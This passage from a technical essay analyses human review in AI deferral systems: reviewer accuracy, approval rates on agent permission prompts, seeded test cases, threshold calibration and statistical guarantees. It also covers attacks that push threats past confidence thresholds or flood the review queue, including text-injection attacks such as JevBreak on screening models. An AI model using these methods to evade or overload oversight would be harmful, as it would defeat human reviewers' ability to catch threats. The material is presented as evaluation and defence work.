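In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) calculated how accurate people are on the images that a threshold would send to them. Sixty people each judged 30 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they saw the label chosen by a network called ResNet-50 and the network's confidence, then said whether the label was correct. In the table, "combined" is R, calculated from the three columns before it.

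| Threshold | Images the model keeps | Model's accuracy on these | People's accuracy below the threshold | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94.4% | 86.4% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| 0.50 | 85.9% | 90.2% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| 0.65 | 76.6% | 93.4% | 80.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.80 | 66.8% | 96.0% | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 0.90 | 57.6% | 97.7% | 75.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.95 | 47.4% | 98.7% | 76.1% | 86.8% |

People did best on the images where the model was least confident, because its wrong labels there were often easy to reject. As the threshold rose, their accuracy fell to about 76%, and combined accuracy peaked at a threshold of 0.65. Operators therefore need to remeasure h whenever they change the threshold.

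These people judged the model's answer, which is easier than supplying one. With two labels, rejecting "leave up" amounts to choosing "flag", but with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a person can correctly reject "cab" without identifying the tow truck in the picture. The combined figures count that rejection as a success, although the system still has no label for the image.

The mix of images also affects the result. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Below a threshold of 0.50, the model was wrong in 488 of the 543 judgements, or 90%. In the full set of photographs, the published figures imply that it is wrong on only about 60% of the images below that threshold. Someone who rejected every label without looking would therefore have scored 90% in the experiment, more than the 83.8% that people achieved. On a real queue, they would score only about 60%.

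To avoid this problem, an evaluator can measure two rates and combine them:

h = p·u + (1 − p)·v

Here p is the share of deferred inputs on which the model's answer is right, u is how often reviewers accept a right answer, and v is how often they reject a wrong one. In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species, which most people can't tell apart. People accepted 89.9% of right labels but rejected only 41.2% of wrong ones. At these rates, h would be about 80% if the model is right on 80% of deferred inputs and about 51% if it is right on 20%. Both u and v can also change with the threshold, so the evaluator should measure them on deferred inputs only.

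### Following the machine's answer

The people in the bird experiment let almost six in ten wrong labels through. They may have done so partly because they trusted the model, but many of them probably couldn't have named the bird anyway. Every group in the study saw the model's answer, so the results can't separate the two causes. Studies that measure reviewer accuracy therefore need a group that doesn't see the answer.

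Explaining the model's answer sometimes made people easier to mislead. When another classifier showed them similar birds from its training data as evidence for its label, they rejected only 33.2% of its wrong labels. A third classifier marked which parts of the birds it matched, and people rejected 53.5% of its wrong labels, though they also accepted fewer of its correct ones (86.0%). On everyday ImageNet objects, the group with no explanation was the most accurate. Each group saw a different model's predictions on different images, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

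A wrong label can also seem reasonable once someone has suggested it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 meaningless patterns that a network had confidently classified as familiar objects. When asked to guess which of two labels the network had chosen, its actual label or a random alternative, people were right 74% of the time. People also tended to agree with the network when asked simply what the picture showed, with all 48 labels to choose from.

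*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) later found that this agreement depended heavily on which images and alternative answers people saw, and that it dropped to nearly chance when the researchers controlled for such details. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This weakens the case that people and networks see alike, but a reviewer who sees a single suggested label has few alternatives in view and may still accept it because the colour fits.

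Time pressure probably adds to the problem. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, cite studies in which people under tight deadlines tended to follow the AI. They also point out that users have reason to check a model less carefully after it has been right several times in a row, and that an attacker can wait until then. They tested this idea on simulated people, and evidence from real reviewers under attack is scarce. They screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and judged that only 9 engaged meaningfully with human factors.

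### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy

Some AI agents ask for permission before actions such as running a command that deletes files. The user then reviews a proposed action much as the people in the bird experiment reviewed a proposed label. A developer can easily count how often users approve the action, but that count does not measure how well they review.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each approve 950. The first user refuses all 20 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones. The second hardly reads the requests and refuses 50 at random, which on average stops one harmful request and 49 harmless ones.

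| | Approval rate | Correct decisions | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 95% | 97.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Careless user | 95% | 93.2% | 1 of 20 |

Both users have the same approval rate, and their accuracies look similar because harmful requests are so rare. The useful measure is the share of harmful requests that each user stops. A high approval rate might mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful. To find out which, the developer has to know which requests were harmful, for instance by inserting some in a test environment where approving them does no damage.

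### Rare targets and long shifts

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes how Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. People missed 7% of the targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

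According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), people who rarely find a target seem to become less willing to report one and quicker to decide that nothing is there. They also seem to look directly at fewer objects before giving up. Both changes save time when almost every search finds nothing.

Professional experience does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff. The targets these professionals look for are rarer than those in many of the laboratory tests. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) notes that about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease.

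Testing a deferring system with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs will therefore probably overestimate reviewers' accuracy. Suppose 10 of the forum's 1,000 messages are threats, and the rule defers 200 messages to the moderators, including 8 of the threats. Threats then make up 4% of the queue, four times their share of the full traffic. This should help the moderators, but threats are still much rarer than in a test where half the inputs are attacks. The exact miss rates from the experiments may not apply to the moderators, because the experiments involved searching images and the moderators read text.

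Reviewers may also become less accurate as a shift goes on. The usual evidence comes from vigilance experiments, in which people watch for an occasional signal over a long period. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these signals are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Messages stay on the screen too, so a moderator can't miss one by looking away for a moment. Since the experiments may not apply to moderators, operators should measure any decline in their own reviewers by comparing accuracy early and late in a shift on randomly assigned inputs.

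### Blind first judgements and second readers

A simple way to limit over-reliance is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the reasoning in an article about software security. If b is the chance that the first checker fails on an input and t is the chance that the second fails on it too, the average chance that an error gets past both is

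E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same inputs. It is often positive even for people who work separately, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first no longer judges independently, which can raise the covariance further. Ghanem argues this from theory and did not test it on reviewers. However, reviewers who judge before seeing the model's answer can't use it when it would have helped. The forum could show the answer after the moderator has decided, and send the message to a colleague if the moderator and the model disagree.

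The same formula shows how much a second reader can add. If two moderators each miss a share m of the threats they read, and r is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each moderator misses 30% of threats (m = 30%) and their misses are independent, both would miss the same 9% of threats. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.5, that share rises to 19.5%. The second moderator also adds false alarms if the forum flags every message that either moderator flags. Two moderators who each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages could together wrongly flag up to 10% of them.

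Steyvers and colleagues found that combining two people's answers, weighted by each person's confidence, was more accurate than using one person's answer. But they estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people's underlying confidence in the possible labels, compared with about 0.4 between a person and a network. This suggests that a second person repeats more of the first person's mistakes than a network would, but these correlations can't replace r in the formula because they aren't correlations between misses. Under attack, though, a second network may be a bad replacement for the second person, because the attacker can target it as well.

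Working together may be less useful than working separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to a search task to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not increase the number of rare targets found, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

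### Seeded test cases

Bursts like these are one use of seeded test cases, inputs with known answers that an operator slips into the normal queue. Seeding could therefore make reviewers more alert as well as measure their accuracy, but the evidence that it makes them more alert is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) compared inserting test cases with having two people read each scan, and found that the test cases did not increase the share of targets detected. Other researchers have tried changing the reward for finding a rare target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards helped people find rare targets quickly and accurately, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

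Feedback may also affect accuracy, since reviewers in many jobs never learn which targets they missed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools studies on this question. Giving feedback only on seeded cases shows reviewers some of their mistakes, but it also teaches them what seeded cases look like, so the operator has to keep making new ones.

Seeding measures the catch rate without anyone having to adjudicate the answers. Seeding more threats makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes threats more common in the queue, and reviewers may then catch more of them than they would otherwise. If the forum adds two threats a day to a queue of about 200 messages, they make up only about 1% of it, but reaching 300 takes 150 days. If it adds 20 a day, it reaches 300 in 15 days, but about one message in eleven is now a test. The catch rate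 measured at 20 a day would probably be higher than the actual rate once the operators stop seeding.

The seeded threats must also resemble real attacks and arrive through the normal channel. If moderators can recognize a test by its wording or the account that posted it, the score measures only how they perform when they know they are being tested. Operators who can't imitate current attacks well should update the seeded messages whenever they find a new attack.

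Seeded cases can also show whether reviewers repeat the model's mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on flaws produced by the system it checks by its miss rate on independently seeded flaws. Suppose the forum's moderators miss 30% of the deferred threats that the model had labelled "leave up", but 15% of the threats that the operators chose without looking at the model's predictions. The ratio is 2, so the moderators are twice as likely to miss a threat that the model missed as one the operators chose independently. If the ratio falls towards 1 when the operators hide the model's answer, the moderators had been following it. If it stays near 2, the same messages are probably hard for both the moderators and the model.

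## Computing the share of inputs that needs review

A deferral rule rarely sends attacked and ordinary inputs to people at the same rate, so the number of reviews depends on how many attacks arrive. Let p be the attack share, D_ord the share of ordinary inputs that the rule defers, and D_att the share of attacked inputs that it defers. Then

review share = (1 − p)·D_ord + p·D_att

System reliability divides in the same way, and each part follows the identity for accepted and deferred inputs:

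R = (1 − p)·R_ord + p·R_att

R_ord = (1 − D_ord)·a_ord + D_ord·h_ord

R_att = (1 − D_att)·a_att + D_att·h_att

The a terms are the model's accuracy on the inputs it accepts, and the h terms are the reviewers' accuracy on the inputs they receive.

Operators usually don't know p, but they can measure the other quantities on two test sets, one of ordinary inputs and one of adaptive attacks. They can then calculate the review share and reliability for every plausible value of p.

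### A day's messages at threshold A

Suppose the forum has grown to 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% are attacks. This example is invented, and its figures replace the earlier ones. Threshold A defers 10% of ordinary messages and 60% of attacks. The model is right on 99.5% of the ordinary messages it accepts and wrong on every attack it accepts. Moderators are right on 97% of the ordinary messages they receive and 90% of the attacks.

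The moderators then read 9,900 ordinary messages and 600 attacks, so the review share is 10.5%. The model makes about 446 errors on the ordinary messages it accepts and lets 400 attacks through. The moderators make 297 errors on ordinary messages and 60 on attacks. These add up to about 1,203 errors, so the reliability is 98.8%.

People working without the model would be right on 98% of ordinary messages and 90% of attacks, or 97.9% overall. The system's overall reliability is almost a percentage point higher. But it decides only 540 of the 1,000 attacks correctly, so its reliability on attacks is 54%, 36 points below that of people.

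The overall comparison holds only while attacks are rare. On ordinary messages the system is right 99.25% of the time, 1.25 points more than people. The two are equally reliable when

1.25·(1 − p) = 36·p

which gives p ≈ 3.4%. If the 99,000 ordinary messages stay the same, attackers would have to send about 3,440 messages a day instead of 1,000 to make the system less reliable than people. A single person with a script could do that.

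### A stricter threshold

At threshold B, the system defers 30% of ordinary messages and 85% of attacks. The model is now right on 99.8% of the ordinary messages it accepts. The moderators are right on 97.8% of the ordinary messages they receive and still right on 90% of attacks.

| | Messages, A | Errors, A | Messages, B | Errors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, accepted | 89,100 | 446 | 69,300 | 139 |
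| Ordinary, deferred | 9,900 | 297 | 29,700 | 653 |
| Attacks, accepted | 400 | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| Attacks, deferred | 600 | 60 | 850 | 85 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,203 | 100,000 | 1,027 |

The review share rises from 10.5% to 30.6%, and errors fall from about 1,203 to 1,027. The moderators read 20,050 more messages a day to prevent 176 errors, about 114 more messages for each error prevented.

All of the improvement comes from attacks. Errors on ordinary messages rise slightly, from about 743 to 792. The change in threshold sends another 19,800 ordinary messages to the moderators, and the model would have made 307 errors on these. If the moderators still make 297 errors on the original 9,900, they make 356 on the new ones, 49 more than the model would have. Their average accuracy on ordinary messages still goes up because the new messages are easier than the original ones.

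In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) calculate how the value of a review falls as the model becomes more certain. They assume that the model chooses between two labels, that its probabilities are accurate, and that reviewers never err. If the model gives one label a probability of q, reviewing the input prevents an error with probability min(q, 1 − q). This is 0.5 when q is 0.5, but only 0.05 when q is 0.95. An operator who can review only a fixed number of inputs should therefore choose those with q closest to 0.5.

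With perfect reviewers, a review may add very little accuracy but never reduces it. If moderators are right on 98% of messages, reviewing a message to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 raises accuracy by three percentage points, while reviewing one at 0.99 lowers it by one point. This is how threshold B can add errors on ordinary messages.

The calculation also fails for attacks. If a disguised threat gets a "leave up" probability of 0.96, Muric and Minton's formula gives a review a value of 0.04. But the model is wrong about this message, and a moderator would catch the threat nine times out of ten, so the review is worth 0.90.

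Whether threshold B leads to fewer errors than A depends on the attack share. Below about 0.2%, B leads to more errors in total, even though it requires three times as many reviews. The next table gives the results for other attack shares, assuming the deferral rates and accuracies stay the same.

| Attack share | Review share, A | Reliability, A | Review share, B | Reliability, B | People alone |
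|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 99.3% | 30.0% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 98.8% | 30.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 97.0% | 32.8% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 94.7% | 35.5% | 96.9% | 97.2% |

People overtake the system at an attack share of about 8.2% with threshold B, compared with 3.4% with threshold A.

### Matching people on attacked messages

Threshold B raises reliability on attacked messages from 54% to 76.5%, which is still 13.5 points below people. Suppose the operators want to come within two points, so that R_att must be at least 88%. Since the model is wrong on every attack it accepts, only the moderators contribute correct decisions:

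R_att = 0.90·D_att ≥ 0.88

D_att ≥ 0.978

The system has to defer at least 97.8% of attacks, so no more than 22 of the 1,000 can go without review by the moderators. With threshold B, even perfect moderators would bring R_att only to 85%, which is below the target, because they never see the other 15% of attacks. If the moderators were right on less than 88% of attacks, the system would miss the target even if it deferred every message.

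Reaching 97.8% by raising the threshold could create much more work for the moderators. Between A and B, they read about 79 more ordinary messages for each additional attack they receive. If a threshold that defers 97.8% of attacks also defers 80% of ordinary messages, the review share is 80.2%, and the model saves little work. The operators would need a rule that better separates attacks from ordinary messages, with a high D_att and a low D_ord.

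### Choosing the threshold on one sample and testing it on another

In a real system, the operators have to estimate all these rates from samples. If they use the same sample to choose the threshold and to measure its reliability, the reliability they report will tend to be too high. Suppose they try 30 thresholds on 1,000 messages and choose the one with the fewest reviews that appears to meet their target. Some thresholds look better on those messages than they really are, just by chance, and the operators are more likely to choose one of these.

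The standard solution is to choose the threshold on a development sample, freeze it, and test it on a second sample. The operators then use the second sample to calculate a lower confidence bound, a number that would be below the true reliability in, for example, 95% of samples. The system passes if this bound reaches the target. If it fails, the operators can choose another threshold but need a new sample to test it.

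Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, used this procedure to evaluate AI agents that audit medical records. The study comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. In one kind of case, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the patient's record, applied the clinical criteria, and answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also stated its confidence as a percentage, which served as the routing score.

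Sixteen agents worked on the same 750 cases. Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random into two sets of 375 and chose each agent's threshold on the first set. To allow for the bias from choosing the threshold on these cases, they required the estimated reliability there to exceed the target by five percentage points. They then froze the threshold and used the second set to calculate a 95% lower bound on reliability. No clinician reviewed the deferred cases, so they assumed reviewers would get 90% of them right. The evaluation did not include an attacker.

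The table shows four of the agents with a target of 76%. "Ranking" is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Ranking | Review share | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
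| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more reviews. Its confidence predicts its errors less well, so its threshold has to be stricter.

GLM-5.2's estimated reliability of 76.2% is above the target, but the lower bound is 72.5%, so the data don't support the claim that it meets the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro passes only because people review every case. It used only five confidence values, which left few possible thresholds, and every threshold that would have automated any decisions failed the requirement on the first set.

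Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 targets, which gave 496 combinations of agent and target. With the five-point margin, 95% of these combinations passed the test on the second set, compared with 46% without it.

Comparing systems by their review shares at a single target can mislead when the confidence values are coarse. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Yet at the 76% target, Qwen needed review on 61.9% of inputs and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold took it well past the target, to an estimated 87.4%. Operators should compare systems over a range of targets.

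The results also depend on what counts as a correct decision. When Chatrath and colleagues also required the agent to follow an acceptable process, the average review share over all agents and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 shrank from about ten percentage points to five.

A target of 76% is also 14 points below the 90% accuracy that the study assumes for human reviewers. When the target was 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of cases, partly because the margin raised the required accuracy on the first set to 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed accuracy. Without a margin or a confidence bound, 15 of the 16 agents could reach an estimated 85% on the second set with people reviewing between 29.6% and 84.5% of cases.

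### How accurate reviewers have to be

Because Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewers' accuracy, they also calculated how low it could be before each system failed the test. This break-even reviewer accuracy is

h_min = (target − c·a_low) / (1 − c)

where c is coverage and a_low is the lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy on accepted inputs. For Sonnet 5, c is 0.704, and the published figures imply that a_low is about 0.795. The accepted cases therefore contribute 0.704 × 0.795 ≈ 0.560 to reliability, and the reviewers have to supply the remaining 0.200 from 29.6% of cases. That requires an accuracy of 67.7%.

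GPT-5.4's break-even is 80.5%, so it passes only with considerably better reviewers. GLM-5.2 has no break-even because reviewers would see only 10.9% of its cases, and even if they got all of those right, the lower bound would reach only 73.6%.

Readers can use the break-even to check a claim without accepting the assumption behind it. A hospital that measured its own clinicians at 75% accuracy on deferred cases could conclude that Sonnet 5 would still pass and that GPT-5.4 would not. If the clinicians' accuracy also comes from a sample, the hospital should use the lower confidence bound on that accuracy. For 90% accuracy on 300 deferred cases, the 95% lower bound is about 87%.

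In the forum example, moderators must be right on at least 88.2% of deferred messages for the system with threshold A to match people's overall reliability. With threshold B the minimum is 94.1%, because the moderators decide a larger share of messages. Their accuracy over all deferred messages, ordinary and attacked, is 96.6% with A and 97.6% with B. Threshold B, the stricter one, therefore leaves less room for their accuracy to drop, which matters if the longer queue makes them hurry.

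The accuracy assumed for reviewers can affect the review share more than the choice of model does. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered it from 90% to 80%, the average review share over all agents and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and people had to review every case in 311 of the 496 combinations. The effect varied between agents: at the 76% target, GPT-5.4's review share rose from 39.2% to 68.8%, Sonnet 5's rose from 29.6% to 41.6%, and Opus 5's stayed at 22.4%. Reviewers' measured accuracy can easily differ by ten points between kinds of deferred input, so a review share calculated from an assumed accuracy is only a rough guide to staffing.

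Another reason the study's lower bounds are slightly too high is that the study treats the observed review share as exact. A different sample of 375 cases would give a slightly different share, and the method as the study describes it requires a bound that allows for this. For Sonnet 5, the correction would be less than half a percentage point.

Reviewers can pass this break-even test and still be less accurate than the model on the inputs they receive. The test compares the system with a target, but the gain from deferral depends on the difference between the reviewers' accuracy and the model's on the same inputs. For example, the moderators are right on 98.2% of the 19,800 messages that threshold B adds to the queue, while the model would have been right on 98.45%.

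An operator who did not keep the model's unused predictions can still estimate this difference near the threshold. Palomba and colleagues compare the system's accuracy on inputs just above and just below the threshold. These inputs should be very similar, but the model decides those above it and people decide those below, so any jump in accuracy at the threshold is the effect of deferring there. If moderators are more accurate on messages just below the forum's threshold than the model is on messages just above it, the operators have a reason to raise the threshold.

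This method assumes the model's accuracy and people's accuracy would each change smoothly with the score. An attacker who alters threats until they barely pass the threshold breaks that assumption, because the messages just above the threshold differ in kind from those just below.

### Guarantees from a single sample

With a method from Geifman and El-Yaniv, operators can choose a threshold and bound the model's selective risk on the same sample. The method sorts m labelled inputs by confidence and searches for the lowest acceptable threshold by repeated halving. At each step it counts the errors, k, among the n inputs that the current threshold accepts. It then finds the error rate b for which k or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

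sum over j = 0 to k of C(n, j)·b^j·(1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/s

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n, δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and s is the number of thresholds the search tries, which is log₂ m rounded up. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Dividing δ by s compensates for trying several thresholds on the same data.

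If δ/s is 5% and the model makes no errors on 300 accepted messages, b is about 1%. With three errors, b is about 2.6%. So 300 accepted messages are too few to show that selective risk is below 0.5%, even if the model makes no errors on them.

Guarantees of this kind can require many reviews on difficult tasks. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with δ = 0.1%. With a target of 5% errors among accepted images, the network accepted 48.8% of the test images and got 4.7% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, it accepted only 25.9%. A deferring system would have to send people about 51% of the images to meet the first target and 74% to meet the second. If the confidence scores rank errors badly, the search may find no threshold that meets the target.

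Conformal risk control is a newer method that can limit confident errors as a share of all inputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any bounded loss that never rises as a rule becomes stricter. In a deferring system, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts an input and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. This loss never rises with the threshold, because raising the threshold can only turn accepted inputs into deferred ones.

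For this loss, the method chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of confident errors in a calibration sample of n inputs and α is the permitted rate. The probability that the next input becomes a confident error is then at most α. With 9,999 messages and α = 0.5%, the forum could allow up to 49 confident errors in the sample. Threshold A produces about 45 per 10,000 ordinary messages, so it would usually be strict enough.

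The proof treats the next input as one more member of the sample. Suppose the operators knew all n + 1 losses and chose the lowest threshold at which the average loss is at most α. If every order of the inputs is equally likely, the next input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α. The operators don't know the next input's loss, so the method adds 1 to the count, as if that input were a confident error. This makes the chosen threshold at least as strict as the one they would have picked if they had known every loss, and a stricter threshold can't raise the loss.

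A small sample limits what the method can guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, states that α must exceed 1/(n + 1). A sample of 999 messages is therefore too small for a guarantee of 0.1% or better.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a growth that a model would miss in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stronger in this respect, since it fails for at most a share δ of samples.

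Basic conformal risk control can't be used in the same way for selective risk or the whole system's error rate, because both can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If a threshold accepts 100 messages and gets 2 wrong, and a stricter one defers 50 of the correct ones, selective risk rises from 2% to 4%. The whole system's error rate rises on ordinary messages when the forum moves from threshold A to B. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when a loss can rise as the rule gets stricter, the actual risk can exceed α by almost any amount the loss's range allows.

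One correction replaces each loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold, but this works well only if the loss rarely rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that one additional example has little effect on the result. A loss that never rises is one way to ensure stability.

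### Why the guarantees fail under attack

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee covers only inputs drawn independently from the distribution that produced the sample. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which the order of the inputs carries no information. Recent improvements, including *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), still require exchangeability.

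The central step of the proof assumes that a new input is equally likely to have been any member of the calibration sample. An attacker violates this assumption by deliberately searching for an input that gets past the threshold after the operators have set it, so the step no longer holds.

In the forum example, suppose the operators calibrate threshold A on ordinary messages only. Selective risk on these messages is 0.5%, and 0.45% of them are confident errors. If 1% of live messages are attacks, selective risk rises to 0.94% and confident errors rise to 0.85% of all messages, well above the 0.5% that conformal risk control was supposed to guarantee. If 5% are attacks, confident errors rise to 2.4% of all messages.

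Adding known attacks to the calibration sample helps only if future attacks are of the same kind and arrive at the same rate. The operators can avoid relying on the rate by calibrating on ordinary and attacked messages separately. If confident errors make up at most α_ord of ordinary messages and α_att of attacked ones, they make up at most (1 − p)·α_ord + p·α_att of all messages, for any share p of attacked messages. This still doesn't protect the forum against a new kind of attack.

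Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to distribution shift and adversarial risk, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends it to data that are not exchangeable. To cover small alterations, for instance, an operator could set the loss to 1 if any permitted variant of a calibration input would lead to a confident error. This loss never increases as the threshold rises, and the unaltered inputs can still be exchangeable, so the guarantee applies even if an attacker chooses the worst permitted variant each time.

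The worst variant is hard to find. If a search misses some successful attacks, the measured loss is too low and the guarantee is invalid. A certificate avoids this problem, but the operator then has to count every input without one as a possible error. Neither approach covers a threat that someone writes from scratch.

Chatrath and colleagues likewise state that passing their test guarantees nothing if the inputs change, and they recommend continued monitoring to decide when to retest a system. Monitoring total errors could miss an attack that affects few messages, so the forum would also need to run new attacks itself to measure D_att again. None of these guarantees limits the review share, which an attacker can deliberately raise.

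## Attacks that force inputs into the review queue

An attacker can harm a deferring system without fooling the model or the moderators, because every deferred message takes up a moderator's time. Someone who posts thousands of harmless messages that the model is unsure about can delay the review of other messages or crowd them out of the queue.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that screen inputs to AI systems, treats forcing inputs into review separately from evasion. Under the policy tested, an input goes to review once the estimated probability of any of several harms reaches 0.35, so a harmless message only has to look moderately suspicious. Li and colleagues probed this kind of attack but did not pursue it, and concentrated on attacks that change individual decisions. The motive can also be money, as for the specialist in Montreuil and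 colleagues' example, who earns a fee for each case.

### Why forcing a deferral is easy

If an attacker can change an input gradually, as with an image, forcing a deferral is never harder than causing a confident error. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and the attacker moves the image in a straight line to a version where a wrong label gets 0.95. On the way, the predicted label switches, and at that point no label has a probability above 0.5. A system that defers below 0.90 would send that image to a person, so the attacker could have stopped there, with a smaller change.

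To find such a change, an evaluator can look for the permitted version with the lowest top probability:

min over x′ of max over k of p_k(x′)

If this minimum is below the threshold, the attacker can force a deferral. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) uses "underconfidence attack" for a version that lowers the confidence without changing the predicted label.

Text changes in discrete steps, so the argument about straight lines does not strictly apply, but an attacker can still search for wording that lowers the model's confidence. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The attack adds text to the evidence to force a particular wrong answer. When the reported probability of that wrong answer is rounded too coarsely to guide the search, the attack first looks for text that lowers the probability of the model's leading answer. An attacker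 who only wanted a deferral could stop once the leading answer's probability fell below the threshold.

### Counting the rejection of altered inputs

Robust error with detection never penalizes the rejection of an altered input, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can force rejections. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested Stutz and colleagues' training for low confidence on MNIST's handwritten digits, with an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, a twentieth of the attacker's limit.

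The training method probably explains this, since it teaches the network to lose confidence quickly as an image changes. If the largest change in training is 0.3, as in Chen and colleagues' tests on digits, Stutz and colleagues' formula lowers the target confidence in the correct label to about 55% at a change of only 0.02.

Chen and colleagues replace free rejection with a rejection loss, ℓ(r), which is the penalty for rejecting an input that an attacker has moved by a distance r. The penalty is largest for an unaltered input and never rises with r. Their reasoning is that a good model should classify slightly altered inputs itself, whereas rejection may be the best it can do with heavily altered ones. They use two kinds of penalty, where ε is the attacker's limit:

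step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

For each test input, the attacker then picks the permitted version with the highest penalty. The penalty is 1 if the system accepts the version with a wrong label, ℓ(r) if the system rejects it, and 0 if the system labels it correctly. The total robust loss is the average of these highest penalties over all test inputs.

Because the right penalty depends on the application, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of robust error. For each α between 0 and 1, R(α) is the share of inputs for which at least one of these holds:

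- the system rejects or mislabels some version within αε of the original
- the system accepts and mislabels some version within ε of the original

At α = 0, the first condition covers only the unaltered input, so R(0) is the robust error with detection, which doesn't count forced deferrals as errors. At α = 1, rejecting any permitted version counts as an error, so R(1) is the ordinary robust error of a classifier that must always answer. R(1) is too strict for a forum whose moderators have time to read what they receive, and R(0) is too lenient when they don't have time. The difference R(1) − R(0) is the share of inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly when they are unaltered, and on which an attacker can force a deferral but not a confident error.

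In the earlier test of 1,000 forum messages, R(0) was 51.6%. Suppose the attacker may replace up to five letters, and replacing one letter is enough to get 400 of the remaining 484 messages deferred. Then R(0.2) is 91.6%.

The curve also gives the total robust loss for any penalty of these two kinds. With a step, the loss is R(α₀). With a ramp, it is the average of R(α) weighted by t(1 − α)^(t − 1), so a larger t puts more weight on small changes.

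### The trade-off with confident errors

Chen and colleagues' own defence accepts an input only if a search of nearby inputs finds none with a different prediction. The table gives the total robust loss on digits with a step penalty, again for changes of up to 0.4.

| Rejections that count as errors | Training for low confidence | Neighbourhood check |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 24.5% | 9.6% |
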